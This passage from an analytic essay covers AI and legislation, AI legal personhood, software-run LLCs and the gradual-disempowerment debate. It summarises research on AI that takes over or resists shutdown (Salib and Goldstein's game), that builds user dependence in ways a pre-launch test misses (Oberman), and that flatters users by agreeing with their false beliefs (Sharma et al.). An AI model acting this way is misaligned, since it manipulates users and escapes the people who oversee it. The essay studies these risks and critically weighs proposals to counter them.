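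Whoever chooses the options has power even if every legislator reads every word. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal showed in 1978 how this works when voters can only accept or reject a proposal. Suppose the law gives landlords 60 days to return a deposit, and the median legislator would prefer 20. A bill that sets 55 days will pass, because she and everyone who wants a shorter limit than she does prefer it to 60. A bill for 20 days would also pass, so the drafter, rather than the legislature, chooses between 20 and 55.

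Amendments can undo this if somebody notices and has time to write one. AI could help, because a member with no staff can use it to draft a decent amendment in minutes. Lobbyists have long supplied ready-made bills to legislators who lack drafters. A 2019 investigation by *USA Today*, *The Arizona Republic* and the Center for Public Integrity found more than 10,000 bills in eight years that largely copied such models, over 2,100 of which became law. Giving every member a drafting tool might therefore spread power more widely.

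It matters which legislators get AI tools. Albania plans 83 AI assistants that will brief members of parliament on missed sessions and suggest responses in debate, according to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault. Rama promised the assistants to members of his own party, which won 83 of the 140 seats in 2025.

Drafters can gain a third kind of influence by writing long bills. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill of more than 1,000 pages by a single vote. Marjorie Taylor Greene, who had voted for it, said afterwards that she had not known that two of its pages would stop states regulating AI for ten years, and that she would have voted no. The Senate removed that clause by 99 votes to 1. At three minutes a page, the bill would have taken her more than 50 hours to read. People wrote that bill, so the problem is older than AI, but the work of writing long bills used to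 limit how many there were. Software can also summarise long bills, though a summary that left out those two pages would have left her equally unaware of the clause.

### Electronic persons

In all these cases the software holds no office and owns nothing. Harari asked at Davos whether countries will recognise AIs as legal persons. The European Parliament had already considered that question in February 2017. Members worried about robots that keep learning after they are sold. If one injured somebody in a way that neither its maker nor its owner could have foreseen, there might be nobody at fault.

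The Parliament asked the European Commission to consider compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. It also suggested that the most sophisticated autonomous robots could eventually have the status of "electronic persons", responsible for making good the damage they cause. The resolution passed by 396 votes to 123 but did not oblige the Commission to propose anything.

More than 150 specialists in AI, robotics, law and ethics objected in an open letter in April 2018. They thought the Parliament had overestimated what robots could do, partly because of science fiction. They argued that a robot with a legal status like a human being's would have rights to dignity or pay, which would conflict with human rights. They also argued that a status like a company's would require human beings behind the robot to represent and direct it.

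Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant had raised a more practical concern in 2017, that people could use electronic persons to escape liability. If a delivery firm made its robot a legal person with €10,000 in the bank, and the robot caused someone €500,000 of injuries, the victim might recover only the €10,000. Firms can already limit their liability in a similar way through subsidiaries, but that is a poor reason to give them another way to do it.

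The Commission never took up the idea, and in 2020 the Parliament itself said that AI systems should not have legal personality. The EU instead chose to make it easier to sue people and companies. A 2024 directive treats software as a product whose manufacturer is liable for defects, and member states must apply it to products sold from 9 December 2026. This addresses most of the Parliament's 2017 concerns without making robots legal persons.

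### A company with no members

The letter's claim that a company must have human beings behind it may be wrong in parts of the United States. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in 2014 that existing law might already let software control a company that has no human members. He used the limited liability company (LLC), a flexible form whose owners are called members. The route has four steps:

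1. A woman files a short form with a state and becomes the only member of a new LLC.
2. She adopts an operating agreement, the private document that governs how the company acts. It says that the company will do whatever a particular program decides.
3. She gives the company some money and a contract for the computers on which the program runs.
4. She resigns. The company is still a legal person that can own property, make contracts and sue, and its operating agreement still tells it to follow the program.

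The program is not a legal person at any point. It controls one, which for most practical purposes may be enough.

The obvious obstacle is a rule in a model act, adopted by many states, that an LLC must wind up its business after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern replies that an operating agreement can override this rule, because the act lets agreements change most of its rules and does not list this one as an exception. If a court disagreed, the founder could set up two LLCs, make each a member of the other, and then resign from both. Each would still have the other as its only member, since the law allows companies to be members.

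Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who writes about AI, objected in 2018 that this stretches the statutes far beyond what legislators meant. The Thaler rulings support him to some extent, because the judges read patent and copyright law as a whole and found that it was written for human inventors and authors. Company law supports him less, because it expressly allows companies to own other companies. Delaware, where many American firms register, is stricter than the model act and generally requires a company that has lost its last member to find a new one.

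There are practical obstacles too. Banks must find out who controls a company before they open an account, and the tax authority requires a human being's name before it issues a tax number. The founder could give her own name and then leave, but a court might hold her responsible for what the program did next. No court appears to have ruled on a company of this kind.

Lynn LoPucki, then a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, thought Bayern was right about the law and found the result alarming. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) he argued that such companies would do best in crime and terrorism, where having no human controller helps most. The police cannot arrest a program or offer it a lighter sentence for naming its accomplices. The company gives the program an identity, which lets the program trade with people who do not know that software is in charge.

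He doubted that any government could stop this alone. States compete for the fees they earn from registering companies, a company can move its registration elsewhere within days, and states do not know who controls the companies they register. The last point has since become stronger, because in March 2025 the Treasury exempted all companies formed in the United States from a law Congress passed in 2021 that required most small companies to report their real owners.

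LoPucki's argument is weaker on how much a program would gain from controlling a company. A criminal can already use a shell company with a paid stand-in as its director, and a program with a cryptocurrency wallet can pay people without any company. The LLC would matter most for lawful business, such as renting a warehouse or suing a customer who does not pay.

### Bans on personhood

Some states have passed laws denying AI legal personality. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". North Dakota excluded AI from its definition of a person in 2023. Utah followed in 2024 with a longer list that includes bodies of water, plants and the weather. The lists suggest that legislators were at least as concerned about campaigns for the rights of rivers and lakes as about AI.

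None of these laws clearly blocks Bayern's scheme, because the legal person in it is the LLC, and Utah has recognised LLCs for decades. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 comes much closer, since it would declare AI systems nonsentient, forbid them to own property and bar them from serving as a company's director, officer or manager. Even that might not apply to a company registered in another state, since American courts normally apply the law of a company's home state to its internal affairs. It would be simpler to require every LLC to have at least one identifiable human being responsible for it, and that rule would not need a definition of AI.

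The bans are based on the assumptions that a person or company will always be responsible for the machine and able to pay for the harm it does, and that refusing rights to AI has no downside for people. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and the philosopher Simon Goldstein dispute the second assumption in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024).

### The case for limited rights

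Salib and Goldstein consider future AI systems that can make long-term plans and have goals that conflict with ours. The law now treats such a system as property, so its owner may switch it off or retrain it, and it cannot keep what it earns. They argue that this gives both sides a reason to strike first. The payoffs below are invented, but they have the same structure as the game in their argument. Each cell gives the payoff to people first, then the payoff to the AI.

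| | AI leaves people alone | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| People leave the AI alone | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| People attack, for instance by shutting it down | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the AI does, people do better by attacking. They get 4 instead of 3 if the AI does not attack, and 1 instead of 0 if it does. The same is true for the AI, so both sides attack and get 1, though both would have preferred 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and goodwill does not solve it if neither side can trust the other's promises.

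Salib and Goldstein would change the payoffs by giving AI systems the right to make contracts, hold property and sue when someone wrongs them. An AI could then sell its work and keep the proceeds. If continuing trade is worth another 10 to each side, peace is worth 13 to each, while a surprise attack is still worth only 4 to the attacker, so neither side gains by attacking a peaceful partner. But attacking is still the better response to an attack, so the rights make peace possible but don't guarantee it, and each side also needs some reason to expect peace from the other.

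They think a bare promise not to switch the AI off would work less well than contracts. People could gain a great deal by breaking that promise once, and the AI would know that. Contracts are smaller and more frequent, so each side can see whether the other keeps its word before risking more. The argument is about protecting people, so it does not depend on whether AI systems have feelings.

But the argument does depend on how strong the AI is. If a successful attack brought the AI 20 instead of 4, because it could seize everything it would otherwise have had to buy, trade worth 10 would no longer deter it. Trade also has to stay worthwhile, so people must still have something to sell that the AI cannot produce more cheaply itself. Salib and Goldstein's proposal therefore suits a period when AI systems are dangerous but still need people, and nobody knows whether that period will come or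 how long it would last.

It also assumes that an AI would fear losing its property. Gervais and LoPucki doubt that ordinary legal penalties would deter a machine. Salib and Goldstein can answer that a system needs money and computers to pursue long-term goals, so a fine would hurt it even if prison would not. That seems right for the planning systems they describe, but not for a chatbot that forgets each conversation. Such a chatbot would have no use for the rights either.

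A legislature that accepted their argument would still have to decide when to grant AI systems property rights. If it acted too early, firms could use the systems to shield themselves from liability, as Bryson and her co-authors warned. If it waited until a system was strong enough to be a threat, the system might have little reason to trust an offer made only out of fear. Rights are also harder to withdraw than to grant, because a system that has earned money can pay lawyers to defend them.

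## From 2025: the argument that small transfers add up to a loss of control

Salib and Goldstein want to prevent a powerful AI system from attacking people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without an attack, even if each system does exactly what its owner asked. Firms, audiences and governments replace people with machines one task at a time, as machines become better or cheaper at each. After enough replacements, institutions can run without people and have little reason to serve them.

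The paper covers the economy, culture and the state. It mentions law as another field that could be analysed the same way, but discusses the legal system as part of the state. If the argument is right, a patent examiner's drafting software and a shop full of machine-written novels both contribute to the same loss of control, even though nobody planned it.

### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues start by claiming that economies, cultures and states broadly give people what they want, though far from perfectly, and that nothing guarantees this. People influence these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems depend on their work. A government funded by taxes from skilled workers has a reason to educate them, and a general who orders soldiers to fire on a crowd has to worry that they will refuse. This unintended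 influence is easy to overlook because every society has had it.

In one small example, Colorado's caseworkers worked around faulty rules in their benefits software. A fully automated agency would have had nobody to do that.

If machines take over the work, people lose some of both kinds of influence. Wages have made up about 60 percent of US output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. People spend their wages on things they want, which gives firms a reason to make those things. If machines did the work, most of that money would go elsewhere unless governments redistributed it. A strike by people whom software could replace would also put little pressure on their employer.

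Machines can also make existing faults worse. For example, a debt collector can already profit by suing people who probably won't turn up to defend themselves. Software that picked out those people and filed the claims would let the collector do this more effectively.

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive the replacement. A company whose employees check everything would lose business to one that lets its software run unchecked, and governments would fear falling behind others. People would also stop learning skills they expect machines to take over, which would make the machines harder to do without.

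In the milder outcome, people may be richer than ever but have less and less say in where the economy and government are heading. In the extreme outcome, they struggle to afford land and energy because machines use them more profitably. Kulveit and colleagues would call a permanent loss of influence an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term prospects, and they think it could plausibly lead to extinction.

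Parts of the argument are older. In 2019 the AI researcher Paul Christiano predicted a "slow-rolling catastrophe" as machine learning made people better at getting whatever they can measure. For instance, a court that measured its success by how many cases it closed might close more of them while its rulings got worse. In 2023 Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell described a "production web" of automated companies that prefer to trade with one another because dealing with people slows them down. These companies end up with no commercial reason to protect people. Kulveit and colleagues quote both and extend the idea to culture and the state.

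### Laws that people cannot follow alone

In principle, the law sets out the state's duties to people and how they can hold the state to them, and people write, interpret and enforce the law. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI systems already draft contracts and analyse legal documents. They think AI could eventually play a significant role in drafting legislation, interpreting laws and even deciding cases, which would leave less room for human participation and discretion. Politicians might still vote on every law, but they would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law says.

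The legal system could also become "increasingly alien" to the people who live under it. In the extreme case, AI systems write rules that suit other machines and that citizens cannot understand or use without AI help. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would then no longer take part in the legal system as autonomous agents.

Suppose a legislature replaces the rule that landlords must return deposits within 60 days with one drafted by software. The new rule sets the deadline and the permitted deductions using 40 facts about the flat, the tenant and the local market. It may well be fairer on average, but if the tenant's app calculates that she should get back $312 and the landlord's app calculates $270, neither person can tell which is right without using a third system.

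One objection is that most people already can't understand the law. They hire accountants to do their taxes, and a member of Congress voted for a 1,000-page budget bill without knowing about a clause she opposed. AI could improve matters, because a chatbot can explain a lease to a tenant for free at any hour, which would help if she could check the explanation against the lease or with a lawyer. The new danger is a rule that even an expert could not work through by hand. Laws drafted with AI so far don't seem close to this. Porto Alegre's ordinance on water meters, for example, was short enough for any councillor to read.

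### Culture that spreads without people

To explain the risk to culture, Kulveit and colleagues borrow from the study of evolution. Recipes, songs, customs and ideologies compete for people's attention, and the ones that people copy survive. Some spread because they are useful and others because they exploit human weaknesses. Until now all of them have needed human carriers, which has limited the damage they could do, because a belief that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them.

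AI systems can make, spread and select cultural works. Even an assistant that only suggests phrases has some effect on what a writer says. As machines do more of the copying and choosing, works that are easy for machines to understand and reproduce will have an advantage, whether or not those works benefit people.

An early example is "Sydney", an emotionally volatile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and these texts became training data for later models. A few lines of prompting can now make other companies' models behave similarly. Sydney did little harm, but it seems to have spread partly because machines reproduce it easily.

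Machines could also try new ideas and styles faster than people can learn to resist the harmful ones. Societies have taken years to become wary of spam and addictive social media.

Kulveit and colleagues compare the milder outcome to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America. Modern tools help Indigenous artists make more elaborate work and reach a wider audience, but their cultures have little influence in the states around them. Human authors might likewise do well in a niche, or direct machines, while most of culture developed without them. Some might write mainly for AI readers, as video makers now tailor their videos to recommendation algorithms. In the extreme outcome, an ideology could spread among machines even if it destroyed its human followers, so nothing would limit the harm it did to them.

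So far, machines have taken over much more of the work of making culture than of choosing it. Deezer receives huge numbers of AI-generated songs that hardly anyone plays. AI-written novels have sold much better, but people chose to buy them. Recommendation software already does some of the choosing, though it learns largely from people's clicks. The argument about culture depends heavily on machines becoming an audience in their own right, which is the part with the least evidence.

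### When one loss leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections that might let these systems keep each other in check can also spread harm. Governments regulate companies and voters can replace governments, but tobacco companies spent decades using their money to influence both government policy and public attitudes.

Attempts to fix one system can also strain another. If machines did most of the work and the government supported everyone by taxing AI companies, people would depend on a government that no longer needed their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states funded by oil revenue, where rulers can buy the loyalty of important groups and have less need to answer to taxpayers.

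The proposed levy on AI companies to support human creators has the same weakness. An illustrator who used to sell to many customers would lose her bargaining power and depend on one fund, which a change in the law could end. The levy might still be worthwhile, because an insecure income is better than none.

The comparison with oil states gives the argument some support but doesn't prove it. Norway has earned a great deal from oil since the 1970s and is still a democracy. It isn't a clean counterexample, because it had strong institutions before the oil money arrived and still taxes its citizens heavily. Still, its history suggests that people may keep their influence if they secure their rights before the government stops needing their work.

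### Does losing the work mean losing the authority?

Retired people do no paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that retired people live among workers, who expect to retire one day and whose cooperation the state still needs. Nobody can tell from existing societies what would happen if hardly anybody's work mattered.

Authority is less closely tied to work in law than in business. A judge has authority because the state appointed her, and she keeps it if software replaces her clerk. Court rules that reserve decisions for a human judge depend on her keeping that authority. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue more generally that delegation alone does not amount to permanent disempowerment. People may keep the right to decide, the option to replace the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

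However, a judge can keep her authority and stop exercising it. Experiments on human oversight give some reason to fear this, since people often follow bad advice from software even when they are free to ignore it. Most of those experiments were short, while a judge might use the same assistant for twenty years.

### How an adviser gains control

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, offers a mathematical model of such a long relationship. The AI system in the model can only give advice, and the user can always ignore it. Reliance, written ε, is the share of the user's behaviour that follows the advice. After each message it changes as follows:

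new ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

Here η is how much the message builds reliance and δ is how quickly reliance fades. A flattering message has a higher η than a plain answer. If η is 0.01 and reliance never fades, a user who starts with no reliance follows the advice 1 percent of the time after one message and 1.99 percent after two.

The system's reward is the user's approval in each round. In Oberman's numerical example, a message that builds dependence is slightly less useful than a plain answer and gets 0.10 less approval in that round. But it also raises reliance by 0.01, and users who rely more on the system give the same answer higher approval, so the message adds 0.01 to approval in every later round. Approval in each round counts 5 percent less than in the round before.

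In a session of 15 rounds, the first message that builds dependence gains the system about 0.097 in later approval, less than it gives up by sending the message. In a session of 16 rounds, the gain is about 0.102, which makes building dependence worthwhile. If the relationship has no fixed end and reliance never fades, the system does best by building dependence for 64 rounds, until the user follows its advice about 47 percent of the time. After that it gives plain answers, because further gains would not outweigh what it gives up.

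The system therefore behaves differently in short and long relationships, even though its reward stays the same. A safety test before launch can miss this because the user's reliance grows afterwards. Oberman compares such a test with two stronger safeguards: a permanent limit on reliance and a regular reset of reliance to zero.

| Safeguard | Removes the incentive to build dependence? | Limits the user's further loss of control? | Undoes the effects of past advice? |
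|---|---|---|---|
| Test before launch | No | No | No |
| Permanent limit on reliance | Usually not | Yes | No |
| Frequent reset | Yes, if sessions are short enough | Not in general | No |

A court would find either of the stronger safeguards hard to apply. It could wipe an AI assistant's memory after every case, but the judge would still remember that the assistant is usually right. It could limit how often she follows the assistant's advice, but she might have to reject good advice to stay under the limit. Oberman adds that the people who set such limits use AI systems too.

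The model also leaves out some of the best uses of advice. A judge might read a draft, notice an argument she had missed and reach a different conclusion of her own, but the model's user can only obey a message or ignore it. The numbers are not based on human data, and a tool that a court chose for accuracy might not seek approval. The results show that advice can become control under certain assumptions, but not how often this happens.

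### Disempowerment in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They consider a person disempowered to the extent that she has false beliefs about her situation, makes value judgments that are not really hers, or acts against her own values. Because a transcript rarely reveals someone's values, they mostly measured whether a conversation had the potential to disempower the user.

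One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". On a test set, more than 95 percent of the stronger model's ratings fell within one level of a human's. That is only moderately reassuring, because a rating of "mild" would be within one level of both "none" and "moderate".

In 0.076 percent of conversations, there was severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, usually because the chatbot agreed with beliefs it should have questioned. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. Severe potential to distort value judgments or actions was rarer. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for any of these kinds of distortion, compared with under 1 percent of those about software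 development.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048 percent of conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and some had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of them. In 0.018 percent, users seemed to have acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message the chatbot had drafted, which they later regretted. These are probably underestimates, since few people go back to tell a chatbot they regret following its advice.

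To look for a trend, the researchers rated more than 500,000 conversations that took place from late 2024 to late 2025 and received user feedback. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025. A shift towards more personal topics does not fully explain the rise, because the share also rose within those topics. Changes in who gives feedback, or a greater willingness to confide in a chatbot, could also have contributed.

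Two of the study's four authors work at Anthropic, which has an interest in low numbers. The other two helped write *Gradual Disempowerment* and might be inclined to see support for their theory. But the team published its prompts and rating scales, so others can repeat the study on different chatbots.

These results provide little direct evidence about institutions, but Sharma and colleagues suggest a connection. In their view, people will compete with teams of people and AI before they have to compete with independent AI systems. If such teams win business while their human members defer to the software, important work may stop reflecting what anyone values.

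A study of users also misses much of what matters in law. If a judge asks a chatbot to decide an eviction and is happy with the answer, the tenant, who is not in the conversation, may suffer most. When Pakistani judges used JudgeGPT, about a fifth of their prompts left the decision or the reasoning to it. That figure cannot be compared directly with Sharma's rates, which measure something different, but it suggests that ordinary chats may be a poor guide to delegation in official work.

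### Would people notice and push back?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kulveit and colleagues treat the public as too passive and include only feedback that makes the problem worse. People who feel threatened by a technology organise against it, and governments respond in different ways. The Luddites broke textile machinery in England in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Today's opponents of AI have gone on hunger strike, tried to poison training data and won contract terms through strikes. Many people whose jobs are at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than earlier workers were.

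Jedlička also thinks expectations can change events before the technology arrives, just as a rumour of bankruptcy can cause a run on a healthy bank. He calls a social upheaval caused by such expectations a "social singularity". If enough people believe machines are about to take over the courts, they may vote for a ban long before any machine could do a judge's job.

This is a useful correction, but the historical examples show only that people resist, and Jedlička says the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. The American screenwriters support his case better, because they won enforceable limits on AI. He also overstates his case when he says the scenario has only reinforcing feedback, since Kulveit and colleagues discuss regulation, redistribution and protest at length. They doubt these would be enough, partly because AI-assisted police could stop unrest before it grew.

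Jedlička's stronger point is that countries will adopt AI in different ways. Gujarat bars its judges from drafting judgments with AI, while England lets judges use it under supervision. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that countries that hold back lose out to those that don't, but this competitive pressure varies widely within law. A tenant can't take an eviction case to a faster court abroad, so a country that keeps human judges for evictions loses little business to its neighbours. Commercial law is more exposed because companies can choose private arbitration or register in another state. In most other courts, the pressure to use AI comes from backlogs, which a government can reduce if it is willing to pay for more judges.

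People may also fail to notice that they are losing control when they are happy with the AI's help. In Sharma's feedback data, users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe disempowering potential more often than to conversations in general. Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs also gave unusually high ratings, while those who had acted against their values gave low ones, probably because many of them already regretted it. A company or court that relied on satisfaction surveys could therefore miss the problem.

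Robodebt's victims received letters demanding money, which made it easier to notice than a judge who stops reading drafts closely or a legislature that stops employing people who can write a bill.

### Could people reverse it?

Jedlička concedes that the gradual scenario might unfold for years before unrest interrupts it, and that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order. People's ability to change course at that point would depend partly on whether anyone still remembered how to do the work.

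*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes how institutions might lose that ability. Visible crises draw money and experts away from long-term work, and officials hand more decisions to AI because human deliberation looks slow. Once too few people can question the software, rebuilding that expertise costs more than any institution will pay. Within 15 to 20 years in a simulation, human capacity fell too low to recover. Common safeguards, such as ways to contest decisions, delayed this to between 25 and 35 years but did not prevent it.

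Those figures should not be read as forecasts, because Sahoo's equations assume a link between delegation and lost ability, and nobody has measured how fast a real court or ministry declines. The simulation also assumes that artificial general intelligence already exists, meaning systems that match people across most kinds of mental work.

A rough calculation for judges is less gloomy. Suppose a country with 250 judges hands most cases to software, lets the number of judges fall to 25, and then decides to restore the original number. If each judge can train one newcomer at a time and training takes two years, the number of judges doubles every two years and is back to 250 within eight years. Starting from five judges, it would take twelve years. With none left, the country would have to seek help from abroad or learn from old case files.

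On these assumptions, even a small group of practising judges makes a large difference. But the calculation also assumes that the country still has enough good lawyers to recruit and that people still have the power to order the change. Sienicki and Sienicki treat permanence as a separate step in the argument, which requires people to lose both their influence and every realistic means of getting it back. Nothing that has happened in courts or public agencies so far comes close to that; Australia, for example, was able to end Robodebt.

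### Four kinds of remedy

Kulveit and colleagues propose to measure the loss of human influence, limit AI's influence, strengthen people's influence, and learn how to keep whole societies in line with human interests.

The proposed economic measures include AI's share of output, the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and how much money these systems spend without supervision. For culture, researchers would track how much widely consumed content is made by people. This is a better indicator than the number of new works, because millions of songs that nobody plays have little influence. For law and politics, the suggested indicators include AI's role in legal processes and the complexity of legislation, as a rough guide to whether people can understand it.

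Complexity could be a misleading measure, though. People wrote the 1,000-page budget bill, and a one-line law saying that a tenant shall receive "whatever the approved system calculates" would score as very simple even though it leaves the amount to software. It would be more useful to know how often officials reject the software's proposals and whether they can explain the ones they accept.

**Limits on AI** could include mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, taxes on AI-generated revenue, and restrictions on what AI systems may own. Restricting ownership conflicts with Salib and Goldstein's proposal to give AI systems property so that they have something to lose. Both sides want to protect people, but Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI could accumulate influence through peaceful trade, which Salib and Goldstein want to encourage.

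Kulveit and colleagues admit that limits of this kind will probably be mostly "stopgaps". The more money a rule costs, the more reason people have to get around it, and countries that refuse to adopt it may grow richer and more powerful. Still, a stopgap that lasts 20 years could be very useful if people used the time to find something better.

**Strengthening people's influence** would require faster and more representative democratic procedures, better forecasting, and AI delegates that argue for a person's interests. A delegate could help a tenant answer a landlord's software, but she would have to trust it and might come to rely on it in the way Oberman describes.

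Kulveit and colleagues also want AI systems or their outputs to be understandable enough for people to deal with law, public institutions and science on their own. For example, a legislature could give a draft rental law to ordinary people without AI help and ask them what it requires of a landlord in three typical cases. If most of them answered wrongly, the drafters would have to rewrite it. This would make some laws cruder, because a law that people can follow can't include as many exceptions.

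Sahoo would go further and protect some inefficiency on purpose. Institutions that work on long-term problems would have budgets that a crisis could not drain. People would have to deliberate on certain important decisions themselves so that they don't lose the ability. A court could apply this idea by having judges decide a random tenth of cases without AI. The judges would stay in practice, and the court could compare their decisions with the software's. The people in those cases might have to wait longer, and the court would have to justify the delay to them.

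**Aligning whole systems** is the least developed of the four remedies. Kulveit and colleagues think that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough, because software used by a landlord, a tenant and a court could all work as intended and still produce a legal system that nobody wanted. They call for research into "ecosystem alignment", drawing on fields such as ecology and economics, but do not say what success would look like. They write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment.
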